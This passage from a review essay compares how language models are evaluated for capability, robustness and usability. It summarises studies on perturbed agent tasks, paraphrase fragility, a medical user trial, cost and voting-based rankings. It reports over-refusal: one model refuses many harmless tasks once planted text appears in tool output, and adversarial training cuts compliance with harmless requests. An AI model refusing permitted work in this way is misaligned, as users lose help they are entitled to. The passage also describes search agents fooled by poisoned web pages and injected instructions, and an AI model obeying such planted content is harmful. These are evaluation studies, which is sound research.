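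Weakness to one alteration only moderately predicts weakness to another. Xu and colleagues compared the losses that different alterations caused on the same tasks, after adjusting for the clean score and the model. The losses from two alterations had an average correlation of 0.45 if both changed the same part of the task (such as the tool descriptions), 0.37 if both made the same kind of change (such as removing information), and 0.39 if they shared neither.

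The size of an edit also didn't predict how much it lowered the success rate. For Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description lowered the rate by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 and adding a fake one by 4.3. Each group had only about 20 cases, so the net loss was four tasks for rewritten descriptions and one for each of the other edits, and the exact gap is uncertain. But Xu and colleagues give a plausible explanation. A tool with a false description still runs and returns no error, so the agent has no warning that it has misunderstood the tool.

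They also read the full record of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after solving the clean version. In 27 of them, the agent never mentioned that a value or conclusion might be wrong, and it did not suspect in any of the 30 that somebody had changed its inputs. The most common first mistake, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and carry on.

In the takeover calculation with the missing trading multiple, for example, the multiple, 17.1, still appeared twice in the agent's slide deck. The agent searched the deck only for the target company's earnings, then reported the acquisition price, 4.5 × 466 = 2,097 million dollars. It should have calculated (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars.

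All the inputs in a clean benchmark are correct, so a model can score just as well without checking them. That would explain how two models can score the same on clean tasks and differently when some inputs are wrong. But Xu and colleagues audited only failed runs from one model. We would need a similar audit of successful runs to know whether more capable models check their inputs more often.

### Fifteen models over two years

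Rabanser and colleagues tested whether reliability improved as models became more capable. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The second was 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*, because the other 24 contain errors such as wrong answer keys. Each model attempted each task five times, with the randomness setting at zero where the model supported this.

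For each task, they define outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. They then average over tasks. With five runs, the possible values are:

| Successful runs out of five | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

An agent that always fails therefore gets the same consistency score as one that always succeeds. The formula is designed this way to separate consistency from capability. An agent that solves the same 60% of tasks every time scores 1, while one that has a 60% chance on every task would score 0.04 if the evaluator ran it thousands of times on each. With only five runs per task, the second agent would score about 0.23 on average, because its results on some tasks would look more uniform by luck.

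For robustness, Rabanser and colleagues average three ratios of perturbed to clean accuracy:

- after rewording the request, using five paraphrases of each task that GPT-4o wrote in the style of a hurried user;
- after injecting faults such as timeouts into the agent's tool calls;
- after changing data formats, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 might become 2:00 PM.

They also measure how well the agents' stated confidence matches their results, and how often the agents break rules. The qualities improved at very different rates:

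| Quality | Change in newer models |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Still low, with little improvement |
| Robustness to rewording | Modest gains, with large differences between models |
| Robustness to faults and changed formats | Near the maximum for most models |
| Calibration (confidence matches the success rate) | Clear improvement |
| Discrimination (higher confidence on tasks that succeed) | Better on *τ-bench*, flat or worse on GAIA |
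| Safety | Fewer rule violations |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in overall reliability, moderate on *τ-bench* and barely visible on GAIA. Consistency lags most, and their results suggest that robustness follows capability more closely than overall reliability does. Their appendix lists robustness on GAIA among the exceptions that did improve, and they report that robustness generally rises with model size.

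Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. Another possible explanation is that the formula gives a high score to a weak model that fails most tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues offer this second explanation for some models that were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions. Comparing large and small models only on tasks that both can solve at least some of the time would help separate the two explanations.

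The high scores for tool faults may partly reflect an easy test. The harness injects a fault into 20% of tool calls. According to the pseudocode in the appendix, it then retries the call itself up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the faults would reach the agent, or about 2% of all calls. A test this mild can't separate robust agents from fragile ones. This also weakens the paper's finding that robustness is unrelated to task difficulty, because that finding is based on the fault and format tests, where most models score near the top.

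The rewording test separates models better. Most frontier models lost little on τ-bench, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to the number of actions available. An airline agent that slightly misreads a request still has only a few valid actions, whereas an agent on the open web may start a different search and build on the mistake. If they are right, a capability score could be a good enough guide to robustness in a tightly structured application but a poor one elsewhere.

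### Typos, padding and added context

Robustness is more strongly linked to capability on simpler tasks. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks and altered the questions in 15 ways. They put the alterations into four groups: damage to words, such as typos and split words; padding with quotation marks, spaces or blank lines; added context, such as a persona; and paraphrases. For each group, they reported the drop in score caused by the worst alteration. To check that the questions still had the same answers, they had a judge model review 2,400 examples of the four riskiest alterations, and it found five examples that had lost necessary information.

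| Model | Clean score | Drop from word damage | Drop from padding | Average drop, all four groups | Average drop as a share of the clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 6.6 | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 4.6 | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 6.9% |
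| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.7 | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 11.5 | 26.3% |

(GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably lowers its results. The Llama models are from 2024 and serve only as a historical comparison.)

The relative losses in the last column mostly fall as the clean score rises. The rank correlation between the clean score and the share of it a model keeps is 0.81 across all eight models, which is statistically significant, and 0.60 across the five from 2025, which isn't. Romanou and colleagues look at points lost instead, and argue that these results count against the idea that larger models will outgrow the problem, because frontier models lose about as many points as the others. That is true of word damage, which lowered every model's score by between 6.5 and 9.4 points.

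The exceptions would still matter to a buyer. Qwen3-8B beats the smaller Qwen3-4B by about three points on the clean questions but loses more than twice as much to padding. The difference in losses is even larger on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Romanou and colleagues tested separately. Qwen3-32B leads the older Llama 3.3 70B by 65.1 to 53.8 on the clean problems, but with padding it scores 20.5 and Llama scores 49.2.

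Romanou and colleagues also state in their abstract that a single alteration changes the models' ranking in 63% of cases. This figure covers only the six models with downloadable weights, and any swap between two neighbours counts as a change. The researchers ran each test only once, and two of the Llama models had average clean scores less than two points apart, so those two could easily swap places by chance. The average correlations between the rankings before and after an alteration are more informative. They ranged from 0.63 to 0.91, and were mostly higher when the prompt included worked examples.

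A model's answers can also change a lot without its average changing. Romanou and colleagues split the variance in correctness into a part due to the questions and a part due to their wording. Suppose a model answers four questions in four versions each and gets half of the 16 answers right. Wording accounts for none of the variance if the model gets the same two questions right in every version, and for all of it if the model gets each question right in two of its four versions. Wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the models with downloadable weights, and for more than a quarter in the two commercial models. These figures are upper limits because each version was run only once, so they include any random variation between runs.

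In one of their experiments, they gave Claude Opus 4.5 the same 83,870 questions with and without step-by-step reasoning, which comes close to changing capability while holding the model fixed. Reasoning corrected 3,413 answers and made 1,454 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 2.3 percentage points. It also reduced the average loss caused by three kinds of word damage by about 15%, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The more capable version was more robust, but most of the loss remained.

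### The same question in many wordings

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, studied rewording alone. They tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems, adding several paraphrases to each (about eight on GSM8K). They made the models' output as deterministic as possible, and calculated three accuracies besides the usual one on the original wording:

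- strict accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every wording;
- average accuracy, its mean accuracy over all wordings;
- any-wording accuracy, the share of questions that it answers correctly in at least one wording.

The six sizes of Qwen 3 make a useful comparison because they belong to one model family. These are their results on GSM8K without extended reasoning:

| Parameters | Original wording | Average accuracy | Strict accuracy | Strict as a share of original |
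|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 62.7 | 58.3 | 22.2 | 35% |
| 1.7 billion | 83.1 | 77.4 | 47.1 | 57% |
| 4 billion | 90.8 | 85.6 | 59.6 | 66% |
| 8 billion | 93.2 | 87.0 | 62.3 | 67% |
| 14 billion | 94.6 | 89.0 | 68.1 | 72% |
| 32 billion | 94.2 | 88.9 | 67.9 | 72% |

Average accuracy was about four to six points below the original at every size, so the larger models gained little by that measure, though they gained a great deal by the strict one. Any-wording accuracy exceeded the original by as much as 30 points for some models, so they could answer many more questions than they did with the benchmark's original wording. Faghih and colleagues found that this gap was widest for models of middling accuracy and narrower for the strongest.

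Average accuracy can also stay the same while many individual answers change. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wording and when graded by the majority of its answers across wordings. Yet the majority result differed from the original one for 23% of the questions. Some of those changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, which wouldn't affect accuracy.

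Faulty paraphrases probably exaggerate the fragility of strong models. Human annotators agreed with the automatic filter on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs they checked. If the other 7.6% changed the question and were spread randomly, then with an average of 8.44 paraphrases per question, about half of the questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase (1 − 0.924^8.44 ≈ 49%). Even a perfect model would then have low strict accuracy. Such errors would also help explain why average accuracy fell by similar amounts for strong and weak models.

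Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with GPT-5 as a second judge of the paraphrases, which raised agreement with the annotators to about 97.7%. The share of questions on which the majority result differed from the original result fell from 3.09% to 1.98% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.66% to 1.35% for GPT-4.1-mini. For Qwen3-0.6B, the weak model, it rose slightly, from 17.70% to 18.78%. Better paraphrases thus removed between a third and a half of the measured instability of the two GPT models but none of Qwen3-0.6B's, so robustness followed capability more closely than in the first test.

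### Would enough capability settle it?

Two equally accurate models can fail in different ways. One may always fail on the same tasks, which a company can send to a person, while the other fails on different tasks each time. A model that always succeeds is also reliable, so one could argue that better models will make a separate measure unnecessary. In their appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but call it "practically vacuous", because current models are far from perfect on realistic agent tasks and researchers keep making harder ones.

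For consistency, the objection quickly gets stronger as success rates rise. By their own formula, a model with an average success rate of a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.04 at a success rate of 60%, 0.36 at 80%, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. Capability therefore barely constrains consistency at 60% and nearly determines it at 99%.

There is no such minimum for robustness. In principle, a model could solve every clean task and fail every altered one, because a clean score measures performance only on clean tasks. The objection holds only if "always succeeds" includes the altered tasks, but then the model is robust by assumption.

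In practice, models with very high accuracy do seem to be robust to rewording. Faghih and colleagues analysed Qwen3-8B's answers to problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. With extended reasoning, the model solved all of the analysed problems in their original wording and 94.2% of them in every wording. Faulty paraphrases may explain much of the remaining 5.8%.

Agent tasks are a harder case because the alterations can remove or falsify information that the agent needs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best score of the ten models on unaltered tasks, but it still did worse when the tasks were altered.

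### A test that would decide the matter

A robustness score adds information only if it improves on predictions made from the capability score alone. To test this, an evaluator could give a large group of models of about the same age a set of clean tasks and two separate sets of altered ones. They would calculate robustness from one altered set, then predict each model's score on the other, first from the clean score alone and then from the clean score and robustness together. Robustness would be worth the extra testing if including it clearly reduced the prediction errors, especially among models with similar clean scores, and redundant if the errors barely changed.

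The second altered set is essential because noise in the robustness score could otherwise be mistaken for new information. This is a concern with *AgentPerturb*, where the ten models' robustness rankings on the two benchmarks hardly agree.

The evaluator would also need to run every task several times and have people check the alterations, since faulty ones penalise strong models most. This would be expensive, because running *AgentPerturb*'s 25 clean tasks and 300 altered ones five times each for 85 models would take about 138,000 agent runs for that benchmark alone.

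A cheaper version would use pairs of models with nearly equal clean scores, like Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max. The evaluator would check whether the two models' scores on altered tasks differ by more than the scores from two repeated tests of the same model. If they did for most pairs, capability scores would be a poor guide to robustness where buyers most need one. If such gaps were rare, evaluators could run the robustness test only on the last few candidates.

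## Does a capable or robust model also serve its users?

A model can do well on both clean and altered tasks and still be of little help to its users. They may leave out a fact the model needs, fail to pick the right answer from several suggestions, or be unable to afford the model. Developers can also reduce usability when they make a model harder to fool by making it more cautious, because a cautious model may refuse requests it should have answered.

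### A medical trial with the public

The clearest evidence of what users get from capable models comes from a randomised trial. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten medical scenarios to judge as if they were the patient at home. Participants chose a healthcare service, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right service for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

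The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any method they would normally use. Most of the control group used a search engine or went to a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models with no user in between.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
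|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a model were no better than the control group at choosing a service, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, but fewer than half of its responses included one.

The models date from 2024, so these figures don't show how good current models are at medicine. The two main reasons for the gap are more likely to last.

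Some of the loss happened before the model could give a good answer. A relevant condition came up in only about 69% of conversations, averaged over the three models, 26 percentage points less often than when the models had the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the user's first message left out important information in 16. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also responded inconsistently. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

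Performance dropped by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants could barely tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

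The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models tested alone and the participants in identifying conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours longer answers. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and the models may have listed more when tested alone. The choice of service doesn't have this problem because every answer named just one. The gap there was much smaller, and for Llama 3 it wasn't statistically significant.

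The trial shows that a capability score can greatly overstate what users obtain, but it doesn't show that capability scores rank models wrongly for users. Llama 3 was the best of the three models at naming conditions without a user (99.2%) and Command R+ the worst (90.8%), yet relevant conditions came up most often in conversations with Command R+. But the margins of error overlap, and three models are too few to establish a pattern.

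Testing the models without users didn't reveal the problem. The researchers scored the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

They also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. In choosing a service, real people scored only two or three points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher. In naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated across scenarios. The simulated customers in agent benchmarks such as *τ-bench* may well have the same weakness.

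### Reasoning and instruction following

A model also serves its users poorly when it solves the problem but doesn't answer in the way they asked. Several studies suggest this is a particular problem for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) added one to three instructions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, to each of 420 mathematics problems. A program checked whether the answers complied. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, followed all the instructions on only 50.71% of the problems. The researchers also found that training a model to reason often made it worse at following instructions, and concluded that there is a trade-off between reasoning and instruction-following.

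Across the 23 models they tested, however, the rank correlation between a model's score on the plain mathematics problems and its rate of following every instruction is 0.84, so models that were better at mathematics usually followed instructions better too. Both findings can be true, because reasoning training may make a given model worse at following instructions while larger or better-made models do better at both. A developer deciding how to train a model needs to know about the effect of reasoning training, but a buyer choosing among finished models should pay more attention to the correlation across models.

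Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, isolated the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in the same model. The test had 541 prompts with instructions that a program could check. These are the results for four of the nine models:

| Model | Followed all instructions, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Prompts that went from fail to pass | Prompts that went from pass to fail |
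|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5% | 76.0% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.4% | 64.7% | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.4% | 63.4% | 11.8% | 11.6% |

Reasoning lowered the scores of all five Qwen3 models by 0.55 to 3.52 points. It raised the scores of three of the four Hunyuan models and left the fourth unchanged. The overall effect is small and varies in direction, but many individual results changed. Hunyuan-7B had the same score with and without reasoning, although nearly a quarter of its prompts switched between pass and fail.

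Almost any change to a prompt alters some answers, so reasoning may not explain every switch. But the switches follow a pattern. Reasoning helped with instructions that take planning, such as those about counts or structure across the whole answer, and hurt with instructions about exact form, where one stray comma is a failure. In the Hunyuan models, scores rose by 10.6 to 20.1 points on planning instructions and fell by 5.3 to 9.6 points on exact-form instructions. Senthil Kumar sorted the instructions into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results but before looking at Hunyuan, which makes the Hunyuan result more convincing.

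Longer answers explain much of the harm. When Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length, the loss on exact-form instructions in Qwen3 shrank from 8.5 points to around 2. A user who needs a strict format can switch reasoning off, if the product allows it, or check the format with a program. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) also found that reasoning can harm instruction following, and tested a more automatic remedy, a classifier that decides when the model should reason.

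Models are much worse at following instructions about the reasoning itself. In *ReasonIF* (2025), a test of open models, the written-out reasoning followed instructions about matters such as its language, format or length less than 25% of the time, and even less often on harder tasks. This matters to anyone who has to read or audit the reasoning, though people who use only the final answer may not notice.

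### Equal scores at unequal cost

Usability also includes cost, which can differ greatly between models with the same capability score. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the firm's index in November, the same as the older GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. Because the scores are equal, the ratio of costs per solved task would probably be similar.

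Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) gives dollar figures for a similar pair in September. GPT-6 Astra scored one index point higher than GPT-6.1 Sol but cost $3.26 per task instead of $0.72, a difference of $2,540 over 1,000 tasks. The extra cost might be worth paying for some kinds of work, since GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead on the firm's separate index for coding agents.

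Buyers can't work out these costs from price lists, so someone has to run the tasks and add up the bill. GPT-6.1 Sol had the same list prices as GPT-6 Sol, the model it replaced, apart from a larger discount on cached input. It produced roughly 10% to 30% more output tokens, yet its cost per task was 31% lower ($0.72 against $1.05).

Whether more capable models cost more depends on which models are compared. Among models released together, the more capable one often costs more. GPT-6.2 Astra scores five points higher than GPT-6.2 Sol and costs four times as much per token. But a newer model can match or beat an older one for much less money. Most leaderboards mix old and new models, so they can show almost any relationship between capability and cost. Levinson and Feldman make the broader point that a capable model can fail to deliver value if it is too expensive or too slow for the job.

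### A cautious prompt for search agents

Robustness can conflict with usability more directly. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 120 shopping questions and a controlled copy of part of the web. Some planted pages in this copy promoted brands that don't exist. Each agent answered the questions twice, once with a standard prompt and once with a prompt that urged caution about such pages.

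The fooled rate is the share of runs in which the agent endorsed a fake brand in its final answer, counting only runs where it came across one. A language model scored each answer's usefulness from 0 to 2 without being told which pages were fake. The table shows the fooled rate averaged over three sets of planted pages, from crude to convincing, and orders the models by how much the cautious prompt reduced it.

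| Model | Fooled, standard prompt | Fooled, cautious prompt | Usefulness, standard prompt | Usefulness, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 61.8% | 37.1% | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Kimi-K3 | 35.2% | 18.0% | 1.72 | 1.56 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 62.8% | 46.1% | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.0% | 23.4% | 1.69 | 1.42 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55.2% | 40.4% | 1.84 | 1.65 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 62.8% | 51.1% | 1.57 | 1.56 |
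| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.1% | 29.0% | 1.76 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 34.5% | 24.3% | 1.78 | 1.58 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 40.6% | 34.3% | 1.74 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 42.6% | 41.8% | 1.74 | 1.59 |

The cautious prompt made all ten models harder to fool but less useful, and the trade-off varied widely between models. GLM-4.7-Flash's fooled rate fell by almost 12 points, while its usefulness fell by only 0.01. GPT-5.6-Sol lost 0.15 in usefulness, and its fooled rate fell by less than one point, which may be noise. The prompt also raised costs because the models used 24.5% more tokens on average, with increases ranging from 9% for GLM-5.2 to 52% for Claude Opus 4.8.

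This trade-off appears when the prompt changes within one model, but it is much weaker across models. Under the standard prompt, the rank correlation between resisting the fake brands and being useful is about −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten models. GLM-4.7-Flash was the least useful model and one of the two most easily fooled. A buyer therefore shouldn't assume that a model that is hard to fool must be less helpful than its rivals.

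Even the trade-off within each model may be smaller than it looks. Under the standard prompt, every model got a higher usefulness score with the fake pages present (1.75 on average) than without them (1.42). The most likely reason is that the judge didn't know which brands were fake and gave credit for recommending them. If so, an agent that stopped recommending a fake brand would lose some of that credit. Without fake pages, average usefulness was 1.42 under both the standard and cautious prompts, so ordinary users may lose less from the cautious prompt than the table suggests, apart from the extra tokens.

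A profile can mislead if its axes are measured in different configurations. A developer could truthfully report that Kimi-K3 was fooled only 18.0% of the time and scored 1.72 for usefulness, but the first figure comes from the cautious prompt and the second from the standard one, so no user could get both at once. Evaluators should measure every axis of a profile in the same configuration.

Some settings improve results on more than one axis. Turning on reasoning cut Kimi-K3's fooled rate from 47.8% to 38.1% under the standard prompt, and Qwen3.8-27B's from 50.3% to 34.2%. For an agent that searches the web, this benefit could easily outweigh a few formatting mistakes.

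### Refusals that count as robustness

In many safety tests, "robustness" means a model's resistance to people who try to make it do something harmful. This is narrower than maintaining performance when conditions change, and it has a built-in conflict with usability, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score and be useless. Tests with typos or reworded questions don't have this conflict, because a refusal counts as a failure.

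Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) report an extreme case in *AgentAtlas*. They tested eight models on 1,342 invented situations that an agent might face. One axis measured whether the model chose the right kind of next step, such as acting, asking the user, refusing or stopping. Another measured whether it still carried out harmless tasks when a tool's output contained planted instructions.

| Model | Choosing the right next step | Doing harmless tasks despite planted text |
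|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Haiku had the best score of the eight models on the first axis. It scored low on the second because it refused many harmless tasks when its input included the planted text. Seven of the eight models were within 0.08 of each other on the first axis, so a leaderboard based on that axis would have shown almost none of this difference.

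The exact numbers deserve little weight. Another Claude model wrote all the situations and the correct answers, which may have favoured Haiku on the first axis, and no human checked a sample. Mazaheri and Mazaheri warn against using the results to rank models. But a gap of 0.70 between two models tested in the same way is too wide to dismiss easily. Because this is a difference between models, it doesn't show that Haiku would have to give up any accuracy on the first axis to refuse less.

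### Training that moves the frontier

Researchers can test whether a trade-off is fixed by training a single model in different ways and seeing which combinations of scores they can reach. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) did this in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* with adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. The table compares their new method with two older ones, continuous adversarial training (CAT) and MixAT. A model counts as resisting a harmful request only if all five kinds of attack fail. The harmless requests sound dangerous, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

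| Starting model | Training | Harmful requests resisted | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None added | 0% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 12% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 23% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | New method | 64% | 46.4% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None added | 0% | 74.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | CAT | 7% | 54.4% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MixAT | 25% | 38.8% | 77.8% |
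| Qwen2.5 14B | New method | 82% | 46.4% | 77.3% |

(Both starting models are from 2024, so only the comparison between training methods is of current interest.)

All three methods made the models refuse many more harmless requests but barely changed their MMLU scores. On Llama 3, CAT lowered compliance with harmless requests by about 20 points and the MMLU score by a tenth of a point. Someone who looked only at the capability score would have concluded that the training had no side effects.

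The new method was much better than CAT on Llama 3, since it answered as many harmless requests and resisted over five times as many harmful ones. On Qwen2.5 it resisted far more attacks than CAT but answered fewer harmless requests, so neither method was better on both measures. Part of that difference might come from the chosen settings rather than the methods.

Hu and colleagues therefore trained Llama 3 repeatedly, varying how strongly the training held the model to its original behaviour and how many steps each simulated attack could take. They plotted compliance with harmless requests against resistance to the hardest of the five attacks. This gives a frontier for each method, and changing the settings moves a model along it, with more resistance generally meaning less compliance. The new method's frontier lay beyond the older ones. When models trained with the new method were tuned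 to comply almost as often as the original model, they still resisted the attack about as well as models trained with the older methods.

Raising the number of different training prompts for each harmful behaviour from 1 to 16 also cut the hardest attack's success rate, from 54% to 22%. Compliance with harmless requests stayed at around 40%, well below the original model's 66%.

Over-refusal research tries to make models comply with more harmless requests without making them less safe. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied why models refuse harmless requests even when their training data includes correct answers to such requests. Each training example pushes the model's parameters in a direction called its gradient. They found that harmful examples all push in a few similar directions, and that this shared push can also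 make the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound risky.

Their method, GOAL, first finds the ten main directions of the harmful examples. It then removes those directions from the update for each risky-sounding but harmless example. If g is that example's gradient and P projects a gradient onto the ten directions, the model learns from

g − Pg

The updates from harmful examples stay as they were, so the model still learns to refuse them. A second part of the training pushes the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests further apart. Chen and colleagues used only 500 training examples and got these results:

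| Model | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, OKTest | Safety score, JailbreakBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-it | 69.8% → 92.0% | 64.0% → 87.3% | 90% → 97% | 50.6% → 50.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 80.0% → 95.1% | 76.0% → 97.0% | 96% → 96% | 46.8% → 46.8% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 75.1% → 92.9% | 72.0% → 97.0% | 96% → 97% | 53.7% → 53.6% |

Compliance with harmless requests rose sharply in all three models, while the safety score rose or stayed level. OKTest is the more convincing of the two compliance tests, because the training data included examples from XSTest but none from OKTest. On a second set of safety tests, however, Llama-2-7B-Chat's score fell slightly, from 99.8% to 98.6%.

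Ordinary fine-tuning with the same kind of data produced part of the gain. It raised Gemma's compliance on XSTest to 80.9% and its safety score to 96%, although compliance fell on a harder test. Training a model on examples of harmless requests that sound dangerous may therefore solve much of the problem on its own.

These models are from 2023 and 2024, and the original versions refused so many harmless requests that they had plenty of room to improve. A model well inside the frontier can improve on both measures at once. Current models may be closer to it, in which case further gains on one measure would require giving up more of the other. The safety scores are also a less strict test than Hu and colleagues' requirement that all five attacks fail. Neither of their original models met that requirement for a single harmful request. GOAL's results are therefore good evidence that developers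 can reduce over-refusal without making a model answer more harmful requests, but weaker evidence that they can do so without helping a determined attacker.

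## Can several axes be turned into one ranking?

A profile or a Pareto chart leaves the final choice to the reader. Most evaluators who want a single ranking use a weighted average, but changing the weights can change the winner.

### Choosing the weights

Models A, B and C tie when the three axes count equally. The table gives one axis a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each.

| Axis with the weight of 0.6 | A | B | C | First place |
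|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 78 | 70 | 66 | A |
| Robustness | 62 | 70 | 68 | B |
| Usability | 70 | 70 | 76 | C |

Much smaller changes in the weights are enough to change the winner. Model A comes first whenever capability has more than a third of the weight and more weight than robustness, so it wins with weights of 0.34 for capability and 0.33 each for robustness and usability. If every combination of weights were equally likely, model A would win 39% of the time, model C 36% and model B 25%. An evaluator could print these shares beside a ranking to show how much first place depends on the weights.

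On some real leaderboards, changing the weights barely changes the ranking. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how well agents use tools for financial work, averages nine metrics to rank 13 models. Dropping any one metric changed the order of at most one of the 78 pairs of models. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which measures how far a prompt shifts a model's register, the top four and bottom two models stayed the same under every weighting tried, but the order within the top three changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked first under the published weights, but Gemma-3-27B did when one component was used alone.

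Other leaderboards change a lot when their components are reweighted. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) scores how well language models imitate survey respondents. Ranking the models on only two of the score's components gave an order that had a correlation of just 0.50 with the default ranking. But under every weighting, statistical models fitted to the same respondents' answers beat all the language models.

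These checks take very little work because nobody has to run the models again. They also show which parts of a ranking an evaluator can safely report. For example, the same four models may lead under any sensible weights, even if the choice of weights changes which of them comes first.

### Each axis as a voter

Voting can combine the axes without a common scale. Each axis ranks the models, and one model beats another if it ranks higher on more axes. Giving every axis one vote is still a kind of equal weighting.

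Model B beats model C on capability and robustness. Model C beats model A on robustness and usability. Models A and B tie because each wins one axis and their usability scores are equal. If model A's usability score rose from 70 to 71, A would beat B on two of the three axes, while B would still beat C and C would still beat A. No ranking can match all three majority results. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the French mathematician who described it in 1785.

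Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found such a cycle in HELM's results for Formal Logic, one of the 57 subjects in MMLU:

| Model | Accuracy | Time | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 seconds | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 seconds | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 seconds | 1.00 bytes |

Higher accuracy is better, and so are lower time and length. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. These models are old, but any three models with this pattern of scores will produce a cycle.

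The example also shows that voting ignores how large the differences between models are. GPT-3.5's answers were shorter than GPT-4's by about a sixth of a character, and that difference counts as much as GPT-4's 25-point lead in accuracy, even though few buyers would find it difficult to choose between the two models.

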